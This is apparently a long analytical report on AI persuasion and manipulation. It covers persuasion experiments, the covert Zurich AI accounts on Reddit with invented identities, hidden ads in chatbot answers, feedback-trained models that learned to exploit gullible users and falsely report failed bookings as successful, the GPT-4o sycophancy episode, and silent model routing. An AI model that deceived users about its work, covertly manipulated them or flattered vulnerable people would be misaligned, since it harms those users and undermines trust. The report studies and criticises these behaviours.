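### Adjusting during a conversation

There is less evidence on the effect of adjusting to what a person says. In the British study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. But Argyle et al. found that letting people interact with the AI was little more persuasive than a generic message. The results may differ partly because conversations in the British study averaged seven turns, which left room for many more facts, whether or not those facts responded to anything the person had said.

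The amount of information does seem to matter a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat every group. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. It could still respond to everything people wrote, so the loss came from sending less text, more slowly. The loss was roughly ten times what personalization added in the earlier study.

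The earlier study also tested a system that optimizes each reply. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply *y* would shift someone's opinion, given the conversation so far, *h*. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction:

*y*\* = arg max over the drafts *y* of *r*(*h*, *y*)

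Since *h* includes the user's messages, the choice of reply can change each time the user responds. Choosing replies this way made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, but models that AI companies had trained extensively gained only about 0.63. The selected replies from the open-source models contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the study, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from a better fit to the user or from arguments that would have persuaded anyone.

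*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find out what someone cares about and use it to persuade them. In the paper's game, a persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, but the target lacks some of them. The target would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned two particular facts, but would choose a different one if it learned them all. The persuader therefore has to know what the target values and which facts it is missing.

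OpenAI's model o3 did very well at persuading a strictly rational program when it could see the program's values and knowledge. When o3 had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. Yet o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders when the targets were people, significantly so when it could see their values and knowledge. It seems to have relied on rhetoric that works on people in general. o3 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at asking.

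*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of hidden adjustment, though it is small. Its 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot in four conversations. In two of them, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils at every turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through. Before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those with sensing and 26% of those without.

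The chatbot's more assertive style may have been enough to persuade people, even without the signals. It asked fewer questions with sensing than without, and the version without sensing received neither the measurements nor the instructions to adapt its tone. A third group, in which the chatbot had the same instructions but received another person's heartbeat, would have separated the effect of the signals from the effect of the style.

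### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider their view award the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

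*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how software assigned each post at random to one of three arms. In the personalized arm, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In every arm, a model drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then waited at least ten minutes before posting the winning reply, so that it looked like a person's work.

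The accounts invented identities to support their arguments. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third a trauma counselor. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal, professional or social identity. In their prompt, the researchers who ran the accounts falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and said the models need not worry about ethics or privacy.

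The forum's moderators, writing as CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, reported that the university's ethics committee had approved a study using arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The application used a provision for group applications, which need not fully define each study. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers informed nobody and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

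The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members could no longer trust that they were talking to people, a trust the forum needs to work. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes his post).

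The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. They are partly right about disclosure, since nobody can measure how people react to an undetected bot after announcing it. But they could have asked the moderators, who say they often help academics and would have refused this time. The claim about checking for harm is hard to believe, because The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

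The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. After the outcry, the researchers apologized, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Covert experiments on Reddit have continued in milder forms. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts, some posing as human, to give awards to users. The researchers did not seek consent and planned to inform people through one public post.

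### What the Reddit results are worth

The summary reports these results:

| Arm | What the model used | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post and the author's inferred traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with training on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

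Personalization, the most invasive part of the experiment, made no detectable difference. With about 160 posts per arm, the personalized arm's true result could be anywhere from 7 points below to 9 points above the generic arm's.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that later disappeared, leaving 478. They do not state whether they treated the human comments the same way. Without any exclusions, the AI received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is less than half the rate in the generic and personalized arms, though still almost three times the human rate. The human figure also includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however briefly, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts.

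The experiment also can't separate the quality of an argument from the advantage a commenter gains by inventing an identity, such as falsely claiming to be a rape survivor. The Decoder suggests that only the personalized arm used false identities. But if each arm posted about a third of the comments, that arm alone could not account for the 42.9% of comments with false identities in Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis, so the generic arm probably used them too.

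Finally, a delta is a public gesture on a debating forum, and the researchers did not ask posters what they believed before or after, or whether the change lasted. The experiment shows that AI accounts can argue with people for months without members raising the alarm, although Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms. This is useful to know, but the researchers could have learned it without reading anyone's posting history or impersonating victims of abuse.

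### Advertisements inside answers

Commercial persuasion can be just as hard to spot. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one worked undisclosed advertisements into its answers, and one labeled its sponsored suggestions. The advertisements fitted the conversation, so someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Participants did not know the study was about advertising.

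Half of the participants who received advertisements said they noticed no advertising language. Some of them had received labeled advertisements, which suggests that a small "sponsored" tag in a long answer does little to alert users. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Users' ratings are a poor safeguard, because a company that tested this chatbot against the ordinary one might conclude that its customers liked the advertisements.

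Microsoft has run advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023, and Google and OpenAI have experimented with them too. OpenAI has said that it won't let advertising alter ChatGPT's replies. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, which leaves the conversations unchanged. Neither practice is what Tang and Shin tested, but they think personalized advertisements inside replies are only a small step further. Unlike a banner beside an answer, an advertiser's influence on the answer itself isn't visible to the user.

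### Advice that leans toward the model's own side

A model can also steer people when nobody has paid for it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (November 2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, ranging from whether to cancel student debt to which of two programming tools to choose. They first forced each model to pick a side and treated its usual choice as its position. In new conversations, a user then leaned toward one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through.

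Two other models scored how strongly each reply favored the first model's own side, from −4 to +4. Let *s*₁ be the score when the user leans toward that side and *s*₂ the score when the user leans away from it. Then

*m* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 and *d* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2

measure how far the reply follows the model's position (*m*) and the user's (*d*). If the scores are +3 and +1, then *m* is 2 and *d* is 1, so the model pushes its own side whatever the user thinks, though harder when the user agrees.

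When the researchers asked for the best argument for a given side, all six models provided one, with an average *d* of 3.87 and almost no sign of their own position. When a user wanted help deciding, the models differed. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Across all topics, replies gave one-sided criticism of the user's side 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% when it had picked the same one. The models therefore treated users differently depending on their views, which is adaptation even if no developer intended it.

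In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model did not disclose a view of its own. A reply counted as disclosing only if two AI classifiers both labeled it that way, and the figure comes from conversations in which the user described a question someone had asked them. When the decision was the user's own, disclosure roughly doubled but stayed below one reply in five. Models also differ in how often they have a strong view to disclose. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, and Sonnet 5 on only 4%.

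The word "covert" also fits some models better than others. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so users could see that it took a side, even if it rarely presented the verdict as its own opinion. Users have more reason to complain about a reply that appears to weigh both sides but lists only the faults of one. The researchers used a single English wording for each kind of request, so the rates may differ in longer, natural conversations.

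### What makes influence manipulative

People call most of these cases manipulation, and the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but the word is hard to define. *Online Manipulation* (2019), an influential paper by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which usually works by exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, such as biases that everybody shares or that person's particular fears. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes acceptable alternatives, while manipulation takes over part of someone's decision without their noticing.

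The account explains what was wrong on r/changemyview, where posters did not know they were arguing with software that had profiled them. It is less able to explain what is wrong with open pressure. Suppose a user wants to log off from a companion app, and it responds, "Please don't go, I'll be alone all night." She knows the message is meant to keep her there, but she stays out of guilt. The app has given her no good reason to stay and has not removed any option, so this is neither persuasion nor coercion, but most people would call it manipulative. A defender of the account could reply that something is still hidden, perhaps that the software learned in training which users give in to guilt. But the message would be just as objectionable if a designer had written it for everyone.

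Jaidka and Ahmed avoid this problem by defining manipulation as systematically triggering predictable mental shortcuts, whether or not the person notices. This definition covers the guilty user, but it is too broad. A true and vivid story about a house fire triggers a shortcut, and it may be the best way to get someone to buy a smoke alarm.

An argument is not manipulative merely because an assistant hides its reason for choosing it. For example, a user asks whether to replace her gas cooker. The assistant remembers that her son has asthma and begins with the true point that gas cookers pollute indoor air, without saying why it chose that point. This tailoring exploits no weakness, and she would probably be glad of it if she knew.

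Adaptive persuasion can be a problem even when everything the AI says is true. In Moore and colleagues' game, a persuader can win by telling the target only true things and withholding the facts that would lead it to choose another proposal. Lawyers also present facts selectively in court, but the jury knows whom they work for. Someone asking an assistant for advice usually assumes that it is trying to help them decide.

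A better definition would count influence as manipulation if it works by exploiting a weakness in how someone decides, or if it depends on their not knowing something that would reasonably make them trust it less. The companion app meets the first condition, the undisclosed advertisement and the invented rape survivor meet the second, and the cooker advice meets neither. The advice in Pradhan and colleagues' study is manipulative by this definition when it only looks balanced. People could still disagree about what counts as a weakness, since guilt is sometimes a good reason to stay.

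### Do labels reduce persuasion?

Disclosure should weaken influence that depends on people's ignorance, but the evidence on labels that merely identify AI is discouraging. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effects. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that a chatbot was less effective when people knew it was an AI than when they thought it was a person, but the study excluded participants who saw through the deception, which may have left the most trusting ones. Research that Pradhan and colleagues cite found that warning people about a flattering chatbot changed their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence. In the headset study, people gave lower persuasiveness ratings after learning about the sensing, but their opinions moved as much as before. Disclosure always came in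 the second half, so the lower ratings may partly reflect fatigue.

Warnings about motives or bias seem to work better than disclosing that a machine wrote the argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, short messages implied that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party, and the strongest version reduced persuasion by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. This makes sense, because knowing that a machine favors the other side is a better reason to doubt its argument than knowing only that a machine wrote it.

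Even after the strongest warning about bias, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. That could mean the chatbot had given people good reasons, or that they couldn't discount bad ones. A warning may also make people reject accurate information, particularly if the alleged bias doesn't exist. So a fall in persuasion does not by itself show that a warning has protected anyone. Researchers would need to check whether people resisted only misleading claims or accurate ones too.

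## Behavior learned from users' reactions

The researchers behind the Reddit accounts chose to tailor arguments to people's traits. An assistant can also learn from people's reactions to treat some users differently, without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen when developers train a model on users' ratings or on signs that people keep using it, or when they run repeated A/B tests and always keep the version that brings more users back.

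### Training on ratings

Suppose the tutoring app's developers train it on thumbs-up taps. When a pupil gets a sum wrong, the app can either correct her or tell her she nearly had it. Of the pupils, 98% give a thumbs-up to 60% of corrections and 20% of reassurances. The other 2% want comfort, and give a thumbs-up to 20% of corrections and 80% of reassurances. Correcting everyone gets a thumbs-up 59.2% of the time, and reassuring everyone gets one 21.2% of the time. Correcting the 98% and reassuring the 2% gets one 60.4% of the time, more often than treating all pupils the same way.

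If pupils' messages give any clue to their group, training therefore pushes the app toward treating the two groups differently, and the pupils who get reassurance stop learning from their mistakes. The gain from treating the groups differently is only 1.2 points, and it shrinks as the minority gets smaller but never becomes a loss. Experiments are needed to show whether training would find such a small gain.

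*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to manipulate and deceive users when it is trained on their feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second language model rated its replies as those users would, and the researchers trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The conversations covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings that fail, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

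At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could earn a good rating. Bad behavior appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. The booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to pick them out from background details and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' profiles included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them without those hints.

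The attempted fixes did not work well. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but with mixed results. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Common tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) could not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original. When a similar model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

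The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit a 2% minority of users, but not how many real users would reward bad replies, because the simulated users were built to do so. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small today. The experiment also shows how hard this kind of adaptation is to see. In the tutoring app, someone could open the user model and read "struggles with fractions". Williams and colleagues' model had no written rule for treating gullible users differently, because it had learned to do so through changes to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.

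### Training on real users

Meta has since trained on real reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the chatbot. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per arm, giving hearts a modest weight in training produced 9.7% more of them, and a larger weight produced 28% more, or about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

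The new versions were more cheerful. They also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said it repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. This works against keeping people talking, and it shows that what a system learns depends on quirks of the signal that its developers may not foresee.

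Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues broke the results down by topic but not by type of user, so we can't tell from the study whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. The results show that a small number of reactions can change the tone for everyone. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to still be active a week or two later. They suggest training on retention directly in future, though they found retention harder to predict from individual replies.

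### Selection by A/B tests

A company can make its assistant better at retaining users without training it on their reactions. Suppose its developers try 20 changes of tone, each equally likely to make the assistant slightly more or slightly less flattering, and that flattery slightly raises the share of users who return. If the company shipped all 20, their effects on flattery would mostly cancel out, but if it shipped only those that raised retention in an A/B test, it would ship about ten, all of which make the assistant more flattering. This can happen even if the developers think they are only fixing awkward phrases.

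Repeated testing is therefore a form of optimization. It resembles evolution, in which random variants arise and the fittest survive. It also resembles a simple kind of reinforcement learning (training that makes highly rated behavior more likely), in which success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the model changes only after a success. Besides flattery, repeated testing could favor an assistant that ends each answer with another question, hides its doubts so that users don't try a competitor, or recommends a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature for free.

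The argument has some weak points, and it would be a mistake to attribute most of an assistant's character to A/B tests. A test that ends in "ship" or "don't ship" supplies one bit of information, and choosing the best of five candidates supplies about 2.3 bits, whereas Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million labeled replies. Companies also weigh factors besides retention, and people return to an assistant that gets better at its job, so much of the selection may favor real improvements.

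But the candidates often come out of training that already rewarded users' approval, and when they do, even a weak filter can pick the most flattering one. The number of tests is also likely to grow. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, which makes A/B testing software.

### What an average hides

Suppose half of an assistant's users return the next day. A new version raises the return rate from 50% to 80% among the 5% of users most open to flattery and changes nothing for the other 95%. The overall return rate rises by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points, to 51.5%. By the same formula as for TikTok's holdback group, a test needs about 17,400 users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A large company can easily run such a test.

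On average, 8,700 people in the control arm return and 8,961 in the treatment arm. All 261 extra returning users come from the 870 who are most open to flattery. A version that made the assistant slightly more useful to everybody could produce the same totals, so the company ships the new version and may believe it has improved the product.

The company could have discovered the difference without more data if its analysts had known which users were open to flattery. About 40 such users in each arm would have been enough to detect a jump from 50% to 80%, and a test with 800 users per arm would include that many. But the analysts had no label for this trait, and splitting the results by country or device wouldn't help if such users are spread evenly, because every subgroup would show the same gain of 1.5 points.

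The 30-point jump is deliberately large, but a susceptible group of 5% is plausible. In their *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Mental health professionals told the reporters that these people are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation.

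### Gaining by changing the user

A system can also score better by changing what its users want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. Besides learning to predict better, the recommender can make its readers more predictable, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict.

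A system that optimizes only for the next click might still take the second option, depending on how it is trained. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Learners trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and those trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher and spread, so in large groups cooperation often became common, although no learner's own training rewarded it.

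When a company keeps the winners of its A/B tests, the effect is much like training the system on users' reactions. In a simulated news recommender, this kind of selection raised accuracy faster but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The researchers had programmed readers to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so the simulation can't show how much real readers would change.

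They also tried repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. In ordinary A/B tests, by contrast, users stay in one arm, so a version that changes its users also benefits from those changes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. They let a person's state of mind *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, change from one step to the next. In simplified form, a recommender trained on clicks over a long period maximizes

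*U* = Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*ₜ), summed over all steps *t*

where *R* is how much the person likes the system's action *a*ₜ, given their state of mind at that moment. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Bob ends up satisfied with a system that he would have rejected at the start.

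Optimizing over a shorter period would protect Bob but cause a different problem. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system will serve it if it looks only one step ahead but not if it looks further. Judging the system by Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because the same rule would help people who start out with unhealthy beliefs keep them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious. The strictest allows a policy only if it beats doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing.

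In a simulation, penalizing a recommender for changing users' preferences can make its recommendations better match the preferences users started with. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares recommenders trained with and without such a penalty. Without it, the recommendations scored 7.49 by users' preferences at the time and −0.08 by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. A company that measured only current satisfaction would have chosen the version without the penalty.

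These results show which behavior would score best, but not whether any deployed assistant has learned it. Influence can also be good, as when a tutor gets a pupil interested in fractions, and no formula based on satisfaction alone can distinguish that from Bob's case.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined training on ratings with selection by A/B test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which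 had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained more briefly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then tested a few candidate versions on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just helped train the model. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was a poor check on this fault.

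Some expert testers who try each model before launch said the update's behavior "felt" slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the *Times* the same, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

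The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations, and got a line celebrating "the clean burn of hunger". On Sunday night, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

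The A/B test missed a fault that was obvious within a weekend of the full rollout. Users could not easily tell which version then replaced the faulty one, because OpenAI described it only as an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version from late March that was also sycophantic, while *The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates it to November 2024.

The update reached every user but affected some more than others. An assistant that agrees too readily does little harm to someone with a sound plan but a lot to someone who thinks he is living in a simulation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize for well-being, explains that models trained on approval learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and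 three deaths. These cases were not limited to the few days HH was live, and they don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had no internal measure that could have warned it.

### What has changed since

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes. The last promise matters most for disclosure, because the company had not proactively announced the April update, which it expected to be fairly subtle.

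The tests seem to have helped. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from PCWPlus, reports that in OpenAI's own targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. In early data from real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Outside psychiatrists also judged GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, though not at spotting harmful patterns over a long conversation.

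OpenAI has changed its use of retention less. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention but does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning often does show this, but in the worked example the flattered 5% also return more often. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

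OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should reduce the kind of flattery that, like clickbait, people tire of. It would do little for someone in Bob's position, who grows more satisfied the longer the influence lasts.

Anthropic took 37,657 conversations in which people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance, sorted them by topic, and used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), the rate was 9% overall, but 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A company that tracked only the overall rate would have missed the higher rates on these two topics, where people may be least able to check the advice. A breakdown by topic would still not reveal a model that flattered only a few users within each topic.

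### Is there a duty to look?

A company can disclose only the changes in behavior that it knows about. In April 2025 OpenAI could have told users that it trained ChatGPT on their ratings and compared versions partly by how people used them, but it could not have warned people prone to delusions that the new version would agree with them, because it had not checked. In the worked example, the company could truthfully announce that people come back to the new version more often, but that would not help the 5% who need a warning.

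If companies have to disclose only what they know, they have a reason not to find out. Ignorance is also a weak excuse when the risk is predictable. An OpenAI policy researcher who had studied vulnerable users of the company's technology in 2020 told the *Times* that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Any company that ships whatever raises retention can predict that the gain might come from a small group of users, and that those users might be worse off as a result.

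A duty to look would create two problems. To find users who are open to flattery, a company has to label them, and those labels would be just as useful for exploiting them. Searching through many groups also produces false alarms, as some A/A tests do. Analysts can deal with this by naming a few groups in advance and repeating the test when they find an effect. The privacy problem created by labeling is harder, though a company can avoid labeling its customers by running the new version on simulated conversations with vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues did.

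Some groups are also too small for changes in their behavior to show up in retention figures. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. If a new version raised this group's return rate from 50% to 100%, the overall average would rise by 0.035 percentage points, and an A/B test would need about 32 million users per arm to detect the change reliably. OpenAI found these people by examining what they and the chatbot had written, which it could have done before April.

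It would therefore be reasonable to place a duty on companies that train on users' reactions or select versions by retention, since these practices make such harm likely. Before launching a new version, they would have to examine what it tells people in a few groups at known risk, and check whether any gain in retention comes mainly from those groups. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure to reduce the risks of sycophancy. These measures would keep companies from being the only judges of how thoroughly they had checked. A company that found nothing could still disclose which groups it had checked and how large an effect it could have missed.

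## Silent model switching and hidden limits

A company that finds its assistant harming some users can retrain it or send those users' messages to a different model. OpenAI began switching models this way in September 2025, after GPT-4o had flattered people in distress. Companies also switch models to save money or to keep a powerful model from helping with dangerous work.

### How a provider switches or weakens a model

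A classifier typically scores how likely a request is to belong to a category such as acute distress or attempted hacking, and the router diverts requests that score above a threshold set by the provider. A lower threshold catches more requests that belong to the category, but also more that don't.

When a classifier looks for a rare kind of message, most of the messages it flags can be false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in acute distress, and the classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 messages, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999, so about eleven in twelve flags are false alarms. A provider may accept this if its priority is to avoid missing anyone in distress.

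The best-known router arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was a family of models, some fast and cheap and others slower and better at hard problems, and the router chose among them. OpenAI said the router used signals from the prompt and the conversation to decide when to "think longer". *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router would replace a menu of models that had become a "very confusing mess". Many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, and some suspected OpenAI of passing off answers from cheaper models as its best. The company fixed faults in the router and brought back GPT-4o for paying users.

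A provider can also send a request to the chosen model but make that model answer it less well. Anthropic has named three methods for doing this. The simplest is prompt modification, which changes the text the model processes, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees.

Steering vectors work inside the model. As it processes text, it represents that text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find directions in these numbers that correspond to particular traits or topics. Adding such a direction changes the answer:

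*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers at some stage of the computation, *v* is the direction, and *α* sets how far the software shifts *h* along *v*. When *α* is zero, the user gets the ordinary model.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small add-on without changing the model's original weights. One grid of weights in a medium-sized model might hold 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. A common type of add-on can adjust the whole grid using 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, so a provider can keep one ready for flagged requests with little extra storage.

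In the notation used for the tutoring app, switching replaces the rule *P* with another model's rule, while weakening alters *P* for certain requests. Users may discover a switch more easily than weakening, because the other model has its own name and style, and the provider's records may show which model ran.

### GPT-4o and the safety router

OpenAI announced its safety routing before it started. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), the company wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It explained that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently.

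Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. The Decoder describes tests by a user, Lex, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could not turn the routing off, and one complained of "a model picker that's now basically UI theater".

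Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Turley wrote that when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The router worked message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

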